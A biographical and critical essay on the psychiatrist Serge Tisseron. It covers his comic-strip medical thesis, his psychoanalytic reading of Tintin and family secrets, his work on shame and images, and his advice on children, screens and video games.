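# The life and work of Serge Tisseron, French psychiatrist and scholar of screens and robots

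## Medical training, hospital work and university posts

Serge Tisseron, born on 8 March 1948 in Valence in south-eastern France, is a psychiatrist and psychoanalyst who has written about family secrets, pictures, children's use of screens and, more recently, robots. Psychoanalysis, the theory and therapy that Freud began, explains feelings and conduct partly by unconscious mental life. Most psychoanalysts study people's relations with themselves and each other, but Tisseron has spent much of his career studying their relations with things, including comic strips, photographs, televisions and machines that respond to them. In an interview with Université Paris Cité, he explained that he includes robots because many people may be unable to stop themselves believing that a robot has real emotions and thoughts, even though robots will only simulate them for a long time to come. Psychoanalysts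 are familiar with beliefs that people hold even though they know better.

He came to medicine by way of literature. After school he entered the literary preparatory class at the Lycée du Parc in Lyon, which trains candidates for the École normale supérieure, and an interest in surrealism led him on to an interest in madness. His parents and brother had hoped he would become a primary school teacher, as he recalls in the dedication of his medical thesis, where he thanks them for paying for a longer education. He studied medicine in Lyon. There Paul Balvet, a hospital psychiatrist, introduced him to the world of the asylum, and Tisseron wrote that his psychiatric practice owed Balvet a great deal. *Quelque chose en nous de Paul Balvet*, *Quelque chose en nous de Paul Balvet* (2021)

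 is a portrait of him as a humanist of the public hospitals, whose career ran from 1936 to 1973 and who opposed the old asylum order.

Tisseron moved to Paris before finishing his thesis. He practised in hospitals from 1978 to 1997, and in 1990 he founded a mobile palliative care unit, a team that visits seriously ill patients on their own wards. His thesis contains an early hint of that interest. He wrote that a doctor may have the power to cure but can only have a duty to care, and that a student who takes every illness as a challenge to be won will wear himself out.

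His psychoanalytic training is harder to trace. He had completed it by 1985, when the cover of his first book on Tintin described him as a psychoanalyst, doctor and cartoonist, according to the Library of Congress catalogue record (1986). Publishers and universities have called him a psychoanalyst ever since without saying where he trained or with which analyst. This matters a little because French psychoanalysts belong to rival societies, and a writer's training usually shows which tradition they come from.

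He later earned a doctorate in psychology and the *habilitation à diriger des recherches* (HDR), the French qualification above the doctorate for supervising doctoral research. He had both by 2013, when the Académie des sciences listed them in an opinion on children and screens that he co-wrote. He also did research at the university of Paris X Nanterre. He supervised Olivier Duris's doctorate on the small humanoid robot Nao, which Duris completed in 2021, according to Duris's CV (3-6-9-12, *Olivier Duris*, 2022).

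### The thesis of 1975

Tisseron defended his medical thesis at Université Claude Bernard in Lyon on 19 December 1975. The university numbered it among the theses of 1976, so sources give both years. A 2019 profile quotes him giving the date as 1970, which cannot be right because the thesis's bibliography includes books from 1975. The jury included Balvet and Jeannette Colombel, a doctor of philosophy whose enthusiasm for teaching had helped Tisseron work out how comics might be used in a classroom.

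Tisseron's *Contribution à l'utilisation de la bande dessinée comme instrument pédagogique* (1976) opens with a history of psychiatry in comic-strip form, followed by about fifteen pages of argument. The strips move from the early clinic through biological treatments and the reform of institutions to psychoanalysis. In "Visite", a doctor has 450 patients and a nurse asks a patient not to mention the cockroaches in the coffee. In a strip on shock treatments, the doctors are ecstatic at having made a madman look like the other patients, now that he has lost the funnel he wore on his head.

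Most of the words in the strips come from documents of the period. Tisseron had to condense them to fit the page and admits that he exaggerated in doing so, though he thought the result agreed with historians of madness such as Michel Foucault. He calls caricature a truth proclaimed subjectively. The strips therefore seem best read as polemic built on real sources.

Tisseron chose history because nobody had taught him anything about the past of the disciplines he was studying. He wanted medical students to see that every period, including their own, presents its knowledge as final. He also wanted to change whom they identified with. Medical training pushes students to identify with the senior consultant, and a comic strip could encourage them to identify with the patient instead.

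He explains the mechanism with a fable whose origin he had forgotten. A starving wolf wanders through a drought, and the reader pities it. A small, harmless-looking tortoise appears. The wolf attacks, breaks its jaw on the shell and slowly dies while the tortoise puts its head out and draws it back in. The last frame is identical to the one in which the tortoise first appeared, yet the reader no longer sees the same animal, so the change must come from the sequence.

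The theoretical part rests on a distinction between analogue and digital communication, for which Tisseron drew on Paul Watzlawick and other American researchers of the Palo Alto group. Pictures, gestures and tones of voice are analogue because they vary continuously and resemble what they stand for, as a voice rises with anger. Words and numbers are digital, in a sense unrelated to computers, because they are separate units, either present or absent, and their link to what they mean is arbitrary.

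Analogue signs carry plenty of meaning but have no logical syntax, so they cannot mark time, state a negation or express an abstraction. A drawing can show a man at a table, but on its own it cannot easily show that he never sits there. A picture can also contain contradictory elements. Tisseron noticed that Freud had described the unconscious in much the same terms, as a place without time or negation, and he thought this helped to explain why teachers distrusted pictures and used them only for illustration.

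Tisseron defends teaching with pictures against the objection that a teacher needs to convey one definite meaning and a picture offers several. He replies that words have the same problem. Linguists and psychoanalysts, he argues, had shown that no word or sentence has an absolutely fixed meaning, and that meaning builds up from the arrangement of the parts. A lecturer's delivery also reaches students, including those who retain nothing of the text.

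This answer proves less than he wanted, because words can sometimes be ambiguous and still be more precise than pictures. In his comparison of the two, he himself credits words with negation and abstraction. He also concedes elsewhere that language is the only really effective instrument for thought that is still being worked out. He rules out a philosophical essay in comic strips and describes his own strips as rhetoric, a means of persuading. He can still claim that drawings teach some things as fully as text, especially the passions and conflicts behind a body of knowledge, which ordinary lectures leave out.

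He did not test even that. He writes that anyone who proposes a teaching tool should also propose a way of measuring its value, but he leaves this to later work. His evidence on memory is an anecdote about an American cartoon on nerve conduction. He says that thanks to the cartoon he never forgot which way sodium and potassium ions move, because he always associated them with an odd gurgling noise.

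Tisseron also thought that reading comics might prepare a student for psychiatric consultations. The reader of a comic has to take in words and drawing at once, and the drawing may cancel or reverse the meaning of the words in the speech balloon. A psychiatrist faces the same task with a patient whose voice and gestures contradict his words. The idea is appealing, but Tisseron offers no evidence for it beyond this resemblance.

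Université Paris Cité credits Tisseron with the first thesis in comic-strip form. In 1975 he himself observed only that medical teaching had films but no comics. The strips came out as a book in 1978.

### Paris 7 and the cyberpsychology diploma

Tisseron's main university affiliation has been with Paris 7 (Paris Diderot), now part of Université Paris Cité. He told the university's interviewer that he joined to work on people's relations with digital objects, and then turned to objects that act on their own. He belongs to the university's Centre de recherches psychanalyse, médecine et société (CRPMS), and by 2019 he sat on the centre's scientific council.

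He is an associate researcher there, a status that attaches him to a research unit without making him a professor. Some notices call him "Professor", but he appears never to have held a chair. In his lecture slides *Enseigner à l'ère numérique*, Tisseron (2014) called himself an associate researcher with an HDR, and the university still gave him the same rank in 2024.

In the university interview, given after his election to the Académie des technologies in 2016, Tisseron said that he was now doing less research and more public speaking, mainly to families and teachers. According to the programme of the Académie des sciences conference *L'enfant, l'adolescent, la famille et les écrans* (2019), he had written about forty books of his own and more than 200 articles, and his work had been translated into twelve languages.

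Tisseron founded a university diploma in cyberpsychology, the study of how people relate to digital technologies and how these affect their mental life, with the psychologist and psychoanalyst Frédéric Tordo. In 2020, they recalled in *Cyberpsychologie, le tournant* that they had first proposed it to Paris 7 in 2011–2012, which was "probably too early". The university accepted it some years later, within its psychoanalytic studies. Meanwhile, in 2013, Tisseron founded the Institut pour l'étude des relations homme-robots (IERHR) to study relations between people and robots.

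The two men justified the diploma by arguing that twentieth-century psychology had dealt with people's relations to themselves and to other people, but did not cover machines with simulated personalities or devices inside the body. In *Cinq concepts fondamentaux de la cyberpsychologie* (2020), Tisseron argued that artificial intelligence would force psychologists to rethink empathy, personhood, privacy and addiction, and eventually the definition of a human being.

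The diploma is the university's own certificate, not a national degree. According to Université Paris Cité's *DU Cyberpsychologie clinique et psychopathologie contemporaine*, the 2023–2024 course took 120 hours, taught remotely on Fridays, with room for 15 to 30 students. Psychologists, doctors, nurses and engineers could apply. Students learned about compulsive gaming, online sexuality, and the use of video games, robots and virtual reality in therapy. By then David Fonte was head of teaching, with Tisseron and Tordo as coordinators. Of the students who enrolled in 2022–2023, 83% passed.

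### National bodies and prizes

The Académie des technologies, the French national academy that advises on technology and its effects on society, elected Tisseron in March 2016. Manenti (2016), in the short magazine profile *Serge Tisseron*, attributed the election to Tisseron's work on video games and online communities. The academy is separate from the Académie des sciences, for which he had co-written the 2013 opinion without being a member.

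In April 2019 he helped to organise a joint session of those two academies and the Académie nationale de médecine on children, families and screens, and gave the talk on adolescents. He listed rolling news and fake news among the dangers to them. He has since taken part in the Académie des technologies' working group on misinformation. His *Déclaration de liens et conflits d'intérêts*, signed on 18 September 2025, lists the group among his unpaid activities of the previous five years. The academy has also had a working group on robots, with his former doctoral student Duris as its scientific secretary.

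The same declaration lists his income from the subject of children and screens: royalties on his books, fees for 25 talks to public bodies and associations, and fees for one lecture each to the staff of Oracle, Audiens and CA Indosuez. He declared no shares in digital, educational or medical companies. These earnings are ordinary for a public lecturer, but they mean that he earns money from the topic on which he advises parents.

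His other national appointment was to the Conseil national du numérique, which advised the French government on digital questions. The Conseil national du numérique (2021) announced him as a member on 11 February 2021, alongside the computer scientist Gilles Dowek and the linguist Justine Cassell, who studies conversation between people and machines. Tisseron, Cassell and two colleagues led the council's first publication under its new membership, *Pour un numérique au service des savoirs*, on digital technology and knowledge, which drew on debates among the members, meetings with outsiders and existing research. He also contributed to *Civilisation numérique*, a short book with which the Conseil national du numérique (2022) hoped to start a public debate. The Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique has since replaced the council, and Tisseron is not among its members.

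Université Paris Cité lists among his awards a 2002 prize for books on television and the 2004 Stassart prize of the Académie des sciences morales et politiques. In 2013 the Family Online Safety Institute, an American organisation, gave him an award in Washington for his work on young people and the internet, including his 3-6-9-12 guidelines for parents on introducing children to screens by age.

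## Family secrets, shame and images in his reading of Tintin

Tisseron first became widely known for his claim that the family of Hergé, the cartoonist who created Tintin, was hiding an illegitimate birth. Hergé (Georges Remi, 1907–1983) drew the boy reporter's adventures for more than fifty years. Tisseron reached his conclusion by studying the albums, and biographers later described such a birth. The Académie d'Amiens (2014), a regional education authority, dates the discovery to 1983. Tisseron published it in 1985 in *Tintin chez le psychanalyste*, and later traced both his theory of family secrets and his theory of symbolisation to that book.

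### The knight, the detectives and the singer

Tisseron argued that an ancestor of Captain Haddock, Tintin's closest friend, could be an illegitimate son of Louis XIV, condemned to keep his birth secret (Bidaud, 2017, *Les psychopathologies dans Les Aventures de Tintin*). Haddock follows the trail of this ancestor, the seventeenth-century knight François de Hadoque, in *The Secret of the Unicorn* (1943) and *Red Rackham's Treasure* (1944). Tisseron relied on clues such as the king's gift to the knight of the château of Moulinsart (Marlinspike in the English albums), which has a crowned dolphin as its coat of arms. The French word *dauphin* means both a dolphin and the king's eldest son.

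Other characters seemed to support the same reading. The detectives Dupond and Dupont (Thomson and Thompson in English) look like twins, but their surnames differ by one letter, which raises a doubt about their father. The opera singer Bianca Castafiore often sings the Jewel Song from Gounod's *Faust*, in which a girl of modest birth tries on jewels left by an admirer and imagines that she is a king's daughter. The admirer later abandons her with a child. Tintin himself has no family, and readers never learn whether "Tintin" is a first name, a surname or a nickname. The catalogue of the Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense presents all of these as puzzles to solve in its description of Tisseron's later book *Tintin et le secret d'Hergé* (2009).

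Tisseron concluded from the stories that Hergé had unconsciously depicted a secret of his own family, that one member was the illegitimate son of a nobleman who never recognised him. He also presented this argument to English-speaking readers in a 2002 article in *Yale French Studies*.

### What the biographers confirmed

Hergé's father, Alexis, and Alexis's twin brother, Léon, did not know who their father was. On a Tintin forum, tintiNZ gives the details, citing Pierre Assouline's biography of Hergé. The twins' mother, Marie Dewigne, was an unmarried 22-year-old chambermaid in the household of Countess Errembault de Dudzeele when she gave birth to them in 1882. Philippe Remi married her in 1893 and gave the family his surname. Bidaud refers readers to later biographies by Benoît Peeters and Philippe Goddin for the same story. The story was probably confirmed within a few years of Tisseron's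 first book, because the publisher's description of his *Tintin et les secrets de famille* (1993) already calls that first book premonitory.

The biographers therefore support the claim that Hergé had an unknown paternal grandfather. He has never been identified, but the candidates include Count Gaston Errembault de Dudzeele and King Leopold II of Belgium, who sometimes stayed at the château. Bidaud thinks the grandfather was probably a nobleman and treats the king as a hypothesis. "Probably" seems too strong if the main reason is that Hergé's grandmother worked in a house where such men lived or visited.

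The claim that Tisseron used only the albums also needs some care. Le Moëne (2025) reports, from Numa Sadoul's interviews with Hergé, that Hergé drew on his father and uncle for the two detectives, and that the brothers liked to dress alike. The description of the 2009 book relies on Hergé's admission of this. The admission is an important clue from outside the albums, because it directs suspicion to the father's generation.

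This one success may not count for much, because hidden noble birth is a stock plot of adventure fiction and plenty of families have an illegitimate child somewhere in their past. The Unicorn story also has a simpler explanation. In an essay reprinted in Encyclopedia.com's *Tintin*, Peeters writes that Hergé, then working for a newspaper under German control, chose the most romantic theme he could to keep away from current events. *The Haddock Mystery*, on the official Tintin site, suggests an English admiral and a North Sea fish among the captain's possible origins. Hergé also had help with *Red Rackham's Treasure* from the cartoonist Edgar P. Jacobs. Tisseron's reading might still be right, because a writer can borrow a stock plot for private reasons, but these alternatives weaken each clue.

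A bigger problem is the method's flexibility. Bidaud extends it to a mad professor who believes he is Ramses II, and reads him as Tintin's royal father. When the professor and Tintin drift apart at sea, shouting, Bidaud hears the English words "here" and "son" in the broken French syllables that reach them. With this much freedom, an interpreter could find a royal father in almost any long series. Gérard Guasch's *Tintin sur le divan*, reviewed in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La recherche de la mère perdue*, leaves out Hergé and analyses Tintin as if he were a living patient. A fair test of Tisseron's method would apply it to several authors whose family histories the interpreter did not know, and count the wrong guesses as well as the right ones.

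The biographies also don't show that the process was unconscious. Hergé knew there was a question about his grandfather. He had asked his parents about it and used to repeat their answer to a cousin. He also enjoyed telling colleagues that his family came from Chaumont-Gistoux, the place associated with the château. He may have planted some of the clues as a private joke.

Other therapists and analysts have mostly built on the case. Ancelin Schützenberger, a French psychotherapist, wrote that Tisseron had "reconstructed the life" of Hergé, which greatly overstates what he did. In *With Serge Tisseron* (2001), published in the journal Psychoanalytische Perspectieven, Filip Geerardyn revisits the analysis using Jacques Lacan's ideas and finds the link between Hergé's life and his stories in particular words. Tisseron does not appear to have replied to Geerardyn in print.

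### How a secret affects later generations

According to a lecture notice that the blogger e-bluespirit (2011) reposted in *Nos Secrets De Famille*, Tisseron considers a family secret harmful when the family leaves something important unsaid and also forbids anyone to know that there is something to find out. Ordinary privacy is different, because children may know that their parents have a private life.

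He draws mainly on the work of the psychoanalysts Nicolas Abraham and Maria Torok. Torok, who was born in Budapest and trained in Paris, ran a private seminar with Abraham from 1957 to 1961, as Török and Rand (1998) recall in *A tudattalan fantomjai*. Abraham gave real events and social life a central place in his account of the mind, at a time when many analysts thought that a patient who wondered about his parents' past was avoiding talking about himself or inventing a more interesting family. In *Los secretos patógenos en las familias, y más allá…*, Tisseron (2021) credits the pair with a fundamental role in making family secrets a subject for psychoanalysis. He published a book on family secrets with Torok in 1995.

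The theory depends on a distinction between repression and splitting. Repression pushes unacceptable wishes out of consciousness. Splitting responds to trauma from outside by sealing the experience off inside the personality. Tisseron takes an example from the writer Jorge Semprún, who quotes a concentration camp prisoner planning to lock everything he had lived through in a chest, bury it and forget where. The sealed memory keeps its emotional force, whereas ordinary memories fade and change.

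Tisseron calls this split in the parent the Secret, with a capital letter. The Secret then "oozes". For example, a mother is smiling at her child when her face suddenly darkens, perhaps because something in his eyes reminds her of the brother who abused her. The child notices the change but cannot interpret it. He may decide that he is to blame, or imagine something worse than the truth. Tisseron says that most children of French women and occupying German soldiers, faced with silence about their birth, believed they were the product of rape.

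When these children become parents, their ways of coping affect the next generation, and Tisseron calls these effects "rebounds". The father of the writer Jean-Claude Snyders had survived deportation and brought up his children as though violence did not exist. Snyders wanted to spare his own children this, so he talked to them about violence constantly and bought them toy pistols before they had asked for any. They became anxious and obsessive. Tisseron's earlier article *images et la mémoire* describes the event as unspeakable for the first generation, unnameable for the second, which senses it but cannot name it, and unthinkable for the third.

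This account fits the Tintin case imperfectly. Tisseron says that a child does not know the content of the secret and that the child's symptoms rarely reproduce it. Yet he had inferred that content, an unacknowledged noble father, from Hergé's albums. Either Hergé was an exception or he had consciously guessed much of the secret, and Hergé's questions about his grandfather make the second explanation quite plausible.

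The rest of the evidence consists mainly of cases and memoirs. Janine, a fourteen-year-old patient, spoke about rape so intensely that she seemed to be remembering one, although nothing suggested that she had been a victim or witness. Tisseron traced her terror to her mother, who had warned her about rape since she was tiny, refused to explain why, and grew tense when television dramas touched on it. This is a believable account of how a child picks up fear. But he does not report what, if anything, had happened to the mother, so the case lacks the outside check that made the Tintin inference impressive. Cases chosen after harm has appeared also cannot show how many children grow up with serious secrets and come to no harm. Tisseron himself says that the influence of family secrets is much weaker than the theory might suggest, because children also learn from grandparents, teachers and friends.

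His advice on disclosure is more cautious than the theory might suggest. He thinks that ending the split is what helps, and that the truth alone heals no one. Revealing the content of the secret is seldom the most important part of this and is sometimes unnecessary. A parent can begin by telling the children that a painful secret exists, that it explains the distress they have noticed, and that it has nothing to do with them. Some relatives will carry on as before, because they have learned to live with a divided mind and do not want to change.

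He expects more openness from institutions. He thinks therapists who know something about a person that the person does not know should share it before treating them, or not treat them. The state should let adults see whatever it knows about their biological origins, including the identity of sperm and egg donors. He considers French full adoption, which records a child as born to the adoptive parents, a lie that the state endorses.

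### Shame

Shame is one of the feelings Tisseron always finds in children who grow up with a serious secret. He made it the subject of *La Honte* (1992) and returned to it in his memoir *Mort de honte* (2019), which uses his own family as an example. His paternal grandfather, a village wheelwright, broke down when technical progress forced him to become a mechanic in Valence. His other grandfather apparently bankrupted a café and cinema bought with his wife's dowry, though nobody ever quite said so. Tisseron told Michel Paquot, in *La honte est une tueuse d'émotions* (2019), that his father "sweated shame". His father was generally gentle but had fits of rage, and once tore up a parcel of the boys' books one by one in front of them.

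For Tisseron, guilt concerns something limited that a person can repair. A guilty person can confess or serve a sentence and then rejoin the group. His relatives may be furious with him, but their anger shows that they still care. Someone who is ashamed fears that his relatives will lose interest in him altogether. Shame threatens the three supports of identity: self-esteem, affection for the people one is close to, and membership of a group. The contrast may be too neat, since a family can be angry with someone and ashamed of him at the same time. Tisseron also observes that people who bury a strong shame often come to feel permanently guilty.

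In Tisseron's account, a child absorbs a parent's shame "like a sponge" through upbringing, not heredity. He mentions epigenetics, the study of changes in how genes work that leave the genes unchanged, but his explanation does not depend on it. Living with a parent's unexplained rages and silences is enough for the child to absorb the shame. The child can shed it more easily after understanding that it belongs to the parent.

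Tisseron describes four steps out of shame:

1. Recognise the feeling and name it, which is hard because people hide shame from themselves.
2. Work out where it comes from and what it covers.
3. Recover the emotions that it has smothered, such as rage, anguish and bitterness.
4. Join a group again, possibly with the help of the internet.

Tisseron considers rage indispensable, and he supported #MeToo because it let women direct the shame at their attackers. Unacknowledged rage can turn inwards, and he says he saw many women whose shame led to addiction or suicide. The steps come from his practice and his own life, and he does not compare them with other treatments. Comics helped him because they let him tell a story with his hand, as he did in his thesis. He still worries before every task that he will not be up to it.

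### Images and objects

That remark about the hand reflects his theory of symbolisation, the process by which people make an experience their own through bodily action and emotion, images, and words. Words put the most distance between a person and an event, while gestures keep it close, and Tisseron thinks people need both. For example, someone who has talked through a bereavement still takes flowers to the grave each year and cries. A Secret oozes because the parent has symbolised the event with the body but not in words.

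He argues that gestures do more than communicate, since people use hands-free telephones so that they can move their hands while talking to someone who cannot see them. He also cites research in which Botox injections in the frowning muscles impaired people's understanding of sad or angry texts by 5 to 10%. Such findings suggest that the body takes part in understanding emotion, but they are not evidence for or against the idea that a trauma can reach a grandchild.

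For Tisseron, images lie between the body and words. His *Psychanalyse de l'image*, first published in 1995, treats them as signs, but also as spaces that contain us and means of changing ourselves, physically and mentally. Someone absorbed in a film, for example, feels inside its world and may cry or tense up. In *The Benefits of the Image*, Tisseron (2002) adds that viewers actively create this illusion. When a type of image no longer disturbs them, they invent another that does, because they want to make their inner images visible and understand them. Not everyone succeeds, and images seen before a viewer is ready can do harm. As a remedy, Tisseron proposes that people talk to each other about what they have seen.

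In *images et la mémoire*, Tisseron describes a family preoccupied with the question of an adopted child, where a young child kept asking for the same picture book, about a giraffe brought up by hippopotamuses. The child knew nothing of the family history. But the parents read this story differently from the others, with a slight tremor in the voice or a livelier expression, and the child followed their interest. The book gave the family an image for something the parents expressed with their voices and faces but had not put into words. Tisseron stresses that no thought transmission is involved. His explanation is easier to accept than those that span three generations, because it requires only an attentive child and a parent who reads aloud.

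He extended the approach to everyday things in *Comment l'esprit vient aux objets* (1999). People use objects as tools and as signs of status, but they also store memories and feelings in them and use them to work through experiences. A son may wear his dead father's watch every day to feel close to him, or leave it in a drawer because he cannot yet bear to think about his father.

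## Advice on children, television and video games

Tisseron's theory of images led him to ask how images affect children. In 1997 the Ministry of Culture and the Direction générale de l'action sociale, the government department for social policy, commissioned him to study their effects on 11- to 13-year-olds for three years. He published the results in *Enfants sous influence* (2000), and over the next decade he turned them into advice for parents, teachers and broadcasters.

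### Research on violent images

Tisseron worked with the children in their own schools. He described the study in a 2002 brochure on violence in television news from the Fédération Wallonie-Bruxelles, which runs culture and education in French-speaking Belgium. He used five two-minute clips. Three came from fiction, one from the violent Japanese cartoon *Ken le survivant*, and one from a news report on a cruel hazing ritual among American marines.

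Non-violent images gave the children pleasure in nearly half of cases. Violent ones mostly produced unpleasant emotions, with anxiety, fear, anger and disgust each appearing in 16% of the children. Tisseron gives these percentages without the number of children, so they are hard to assess.

Children who had seen violent images also talked more, imagined themselves in similar scenes more often, and made more faces and gestures. Tisseron concluded that they were using words, inner images and the body to keep stress from turning into trauma. These are the three channels in his theory of symbolisation, so he was probably looking for them. Only a follow-up could have shown whether the reactions protected the children.

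The same children gave in more readily to their group, especially its leader. Tisseron thought that a child who has nobody to talk to about a disturbing image adopts the group's opinions because that is quicker and less tiring than forming his own. Violent images might therefore contribute to gang violence even when they don't make any individual child aggressive.

The children disliked the cartoon and the news report most, and they also talked most about how these two clips were made. One remarked that a little girl in the cartoon ran as if she were never tired. Tisseron saw such comments as a way for the children to distance themselves from what they had watched. He proposed that a channel showing a violent film at peak time should have to pay for a programme in the same time slot about how the film was made.

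He also sorted the children into three groups of roughly equal size, as he recalls in *Le jeu de rôle à l'école maternelle* (2008). Some came to see violence as a normal way to solve problems. Others saw themselves as its victims and became fearful and resigned. The rest wanted to stop it and help the people it hurt.

In *Nouvelles images, violence et nouvelle culture* (2005), Tisseron used these groups to reinterpret an American study by Jeffrey Johnson and colleagues. By his account, 25% of heavy television viewers later behaved violently, compared with 5% of light viewers. He suggested that among the other 75% of heavy viewers, the fearful had probably become more fearful and the helpful more helpful. On this view, violent images make people more violent only if they are already prone to violence. But this is a guess, because nobody had sorted the study's participants into his groups.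 He also says that Johnson measured viewing at the age of five, whereas the study's title refers to adolescence and adulthood.

His other objections are better. In *L'enfant au risque des médias* (2005), he pointed out that the researchers had counted viewing hours but ignored which programmes were watched, and that heavy viewers may have had fewer other things to do. He also cited research in which children were more likely to become violent if their parents insulted them, but not if they watched their parents quarrel.

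He therefore advised parents to talk more and forbid less. A child who acts out a frightening film scene is gaining distance from it, so parents should let him. Parents who want to keep a child from a film should explain that it would upset him, without making it sound like a treat for adults. Tisseron worried most about pornography and television news, because children take both for the truth and so make less effort to make sense of them for themselves.

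### Extimacy

In *L'intimité surexposée* (2001), Tisseron examined why people reveal their private lives in public. He attributed this behaviour to a wish he called extimacy (*extimité*), a word Lacan had used in a different sense. People acting on this wish show others a part of their inner life whose value they are unsure of, hoping that the response will confirm its value and help them make it their own. An exhibitionist, by contrast, shows only what he already knows will charm or fascinate. Tisseron thinks that the wish is old and that convention used to stifle it. Television and the internet then let people seek recognition from strangers as well as from family and friends.

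This gave him a sympathetic view of teenagers online. He argued that a pseudonym or avatar lets them choose which parts of themselves to show and get used to romantic encounters at their own pace. He even thought they were rediscovering modesty in a culture full of pornography.

The distinction is hard to apply because it depends on what a person expects before showing something, which an observer can rarely know. Tisseron also developed it before social networks began counting likes and followers, which reward people for repeating what has already pleased others. In his 2019 abstract for the Académie des sciences, he complained that makers of digital content encourage the fear of missing out and glorify online popularity.

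### Television for babies and the 3-6-9-12 guidelines

Tisseron took a harder line on television for babies, and on 18 October 2007 he launched a petition against it for children under three. Channels for babies as young as six months, promoted as educational, were then arriving in French homes. In his booklet *Les dangers de la télé pour les bébés* (2008), he asked whether a screen might draw babies away from activities that use all five senses, and so weaken their awareness of their own bodies and disturb their relations with other people. He also feared that children would take cartoon heroes as guides, particularly to what they should want their parents to buy.

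In 2008 the Conseil supérieur de l'audiovisuel, then the broadcasting regulator, told French channels not to aim programmes at children under three. From that November, baby channels had to carry a warning. The petition probably helped. American paediatricians had already been advising against screens for children under two since 1999, as the psychoanalyst Sylvain Missonnier (2022) notes in *Vertiges et vertus de l'usage des écrans chez l'enfant*.

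Tisseron devised the 3-6-9-12 guidelines in 2008 to answer parents' and teachers' most pressing questions. An early poster sets out four rules: no television before three, no personal games console before six, internet after nine and social networks after twelve. The association he founded to promote the guidelines has since replaced most of the prohibitions with advice. The last column below comes from its current flyer (3-6-9-12, 2025).

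| Age | Early rule | What the child needs, on the early poster | Advice in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 | No television | To build a sense of space and time | Play, talk and stop the screens |
| 3 to 6 | No console of the child's own | To discover everything the senses and hands can do | Set a screen time and talk about it as a family |
| 6 to 9 | No internet | To discover the rules of social life | Create and play with screens, and explain the internet |
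| 9 to 12 | No social networks | To explore the complexity of the world | Teach the child to protect himself and his exchanges |
| Over 12 | Social networks allowed | To begin to break free of the family's reference points | Don't spy, set family rules and stay available |

At every age, parents should also limit screen time, choose programmes with their children and invite them to talk about what they have seen. In later posters, the association also advises parents to encourage children to create things. By the 3-6-9-12 (2022) poster, it had changed the first need, so that a child under three discovers his senses and bearings "with you".

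The ages partly follow the stages of French schooling. In *Surexposition aux écrans*, the psychologist Flore Guattari Michaux matches three with nursery school, six with primary school, nine with preadolescence and twelve with *collège*, the French lower secondary school. This makes the guidelines easy to remember, which probably helps explain why paediatricians and the state media-literacy body CLEMI have distributed them. But limits a year or two higher or lower would fit the needs in the table just as well, so the ages are best treated as a memory aid based on plausible ideas about child development.

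### The Three Figures Game

The research on violent images convinced Tisseron that schools should offer role play, because some children could talk about what they had seen only after acting it out. Between September 2007 and June 2008 he tried this with four- and five-year-olds. The activity became the Three Figures Game, named after the aggressor, the victim and the rescuer.

Tisseron also had a political aim for his game. In 2005 the medical research institute Inserm had proposed identifying and treating very young children with antisocial tendencies, and a protest movement had formed in response. Tisseron feared that diagnosis would stigmatise children. He called his game the "plan B" for nursery schools because a whole class could play it without anyone singling out the difficult pupils.

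Each session has four steps:

1. The teacher and children repeat the rules. Everything is pretend, nobody gets hurt, boys may play girls and girls may play boys, and everyone who joins in must play every role.
2. The children agree on a scene, often from something they have seen on television.
3. Five or six of them act it out, then swap roles until each has played them all.
4. They talk about what they enjoyed or found difficult.

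The teacher never interprets what a child does, which separates the game from therapy. The most important part is that the children swap roles. Tisseron argued that television moves too fast for small children, who cope by always following the type of character they feel closest to, until the role becomes a habit. One boy with a reputation for aggression refused several times to play the victim. When he finally agreed, as soon as a classmate touched his arm, he cried out that he was being hurt. Tisseron concluded that the boy attacked others because he was afraid of being attacked.

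Tisseron compared 63 pupils who played the game with 78 in ordinary classes, at schools in Paris and the suburbs of Argenteuil and Gonesse. At the start and end of the year, psychologists showed each child six pictures of young animals in conflict or distress and recorded which animal the child identified with. He found no significant difference in how the two groups changed overall. Differences appeared only for the picture that each child liked least:

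- 90% of the children who played the game had changed roles by June, against 77% of the others (p = 0.033).
- Among the 46 children who had begun as aggressors or victims, 8% of those who played were still in one of these roles in June, against 38% of those who did not (p = 0.028).
- The share who identified with a fearful or fleeing animal rose from 22% to 35% with the game and stayed at about 18% without it (p = 0.018).

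These results are weaker than they look, because with several pictures and several ways of grouping the answers, a few differences of this size could easily arise by chance. About a third of the former aggressors became rescuers in both groups, so the game did not produce more rescuers. The extra change among the players was towards avoiding conflict, which Tisseron counts as a success, although his scoring sheet labels it "fearful-flight". Among children who had begun in other roles, 35% of the players and 38% of the rest had become aggressors or victims by June.

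The teachers were enthusiastic and reported more conversation, less playground violence and more games between boys and girls. But they had volunteered to run the activity, and Tisseron did not count fights. The trial is a good reason to run a larger one, with classes assigned at random and observers who do not know which children have played.

### Video games and the word "addiction"

Tisseron has been more relaxed about video games than about television for babies. He wondered whether teenagers like violent games that resemble the news because real news images once left them feeling helpless. In a game, they know the violence is pretend, and they can control it. He offered no evidence for this. He also thinks games give boys a rite of passage their culture no longer provides.

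Tisseron warns adults not to assume that a child who plays as a German soldier identifies with the character. Players often keep several characters and switch between them according to mood, so a parent would do better to ask what other characters the child has and how he chooses between them. Tisseron has also written about using digital worlds in therapy with adolescents, which fits his theory of symbolisation.

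In 2019 he told the academies that moderate play helps some teenagers make decisions faster, while others use games to escape their worries and end up lonelier. He sees a particular risk when a player cares only about sensations and reflexes.

He has generally avoided calling heavy gaming an addiction. The 2013 Académie des sciences opinion that he co-wrote refers to "excessive practices", and according to Missonnier it did not treat even 25 hours a week of the online game *World of Warcraft* as an illness in itself. The problem begins when play crowds out the rest of life. At the 2019 session, the neuroscientist Michel Le Moal said that nobody had established a withdrawal syndrome for behavioural addictions. The World Health Organization, however, now recognises a gaming disorder, defined by loss of control and continued play despite harm. Since this definition does not rest on hours either,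 the two positions differ less than the argument over the word suggests. Slides on the guidelines from the Canton du Valais in Switzerland note that dropping the word does not remove the public health problem.

### The 2013 opinion and its critics

Tisseron wrote the opinion with the immunologist Jean-François Bach, the psychologist Olivier Houdé and the astrophysicist Pierre Léna. They agreed with the American paediatricians that passive screens do babies no good. But they thought touch-screen tablets could help a baby's senses and movements develop, especially if a parent or older child joined in. They also warned that tablets might displace other activities. They advised against long periods of passive television for children aged two to six, but accepted occasional computer or console games with the family from the age of four. They wanted primary schools to teach children about screens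 and self-control.

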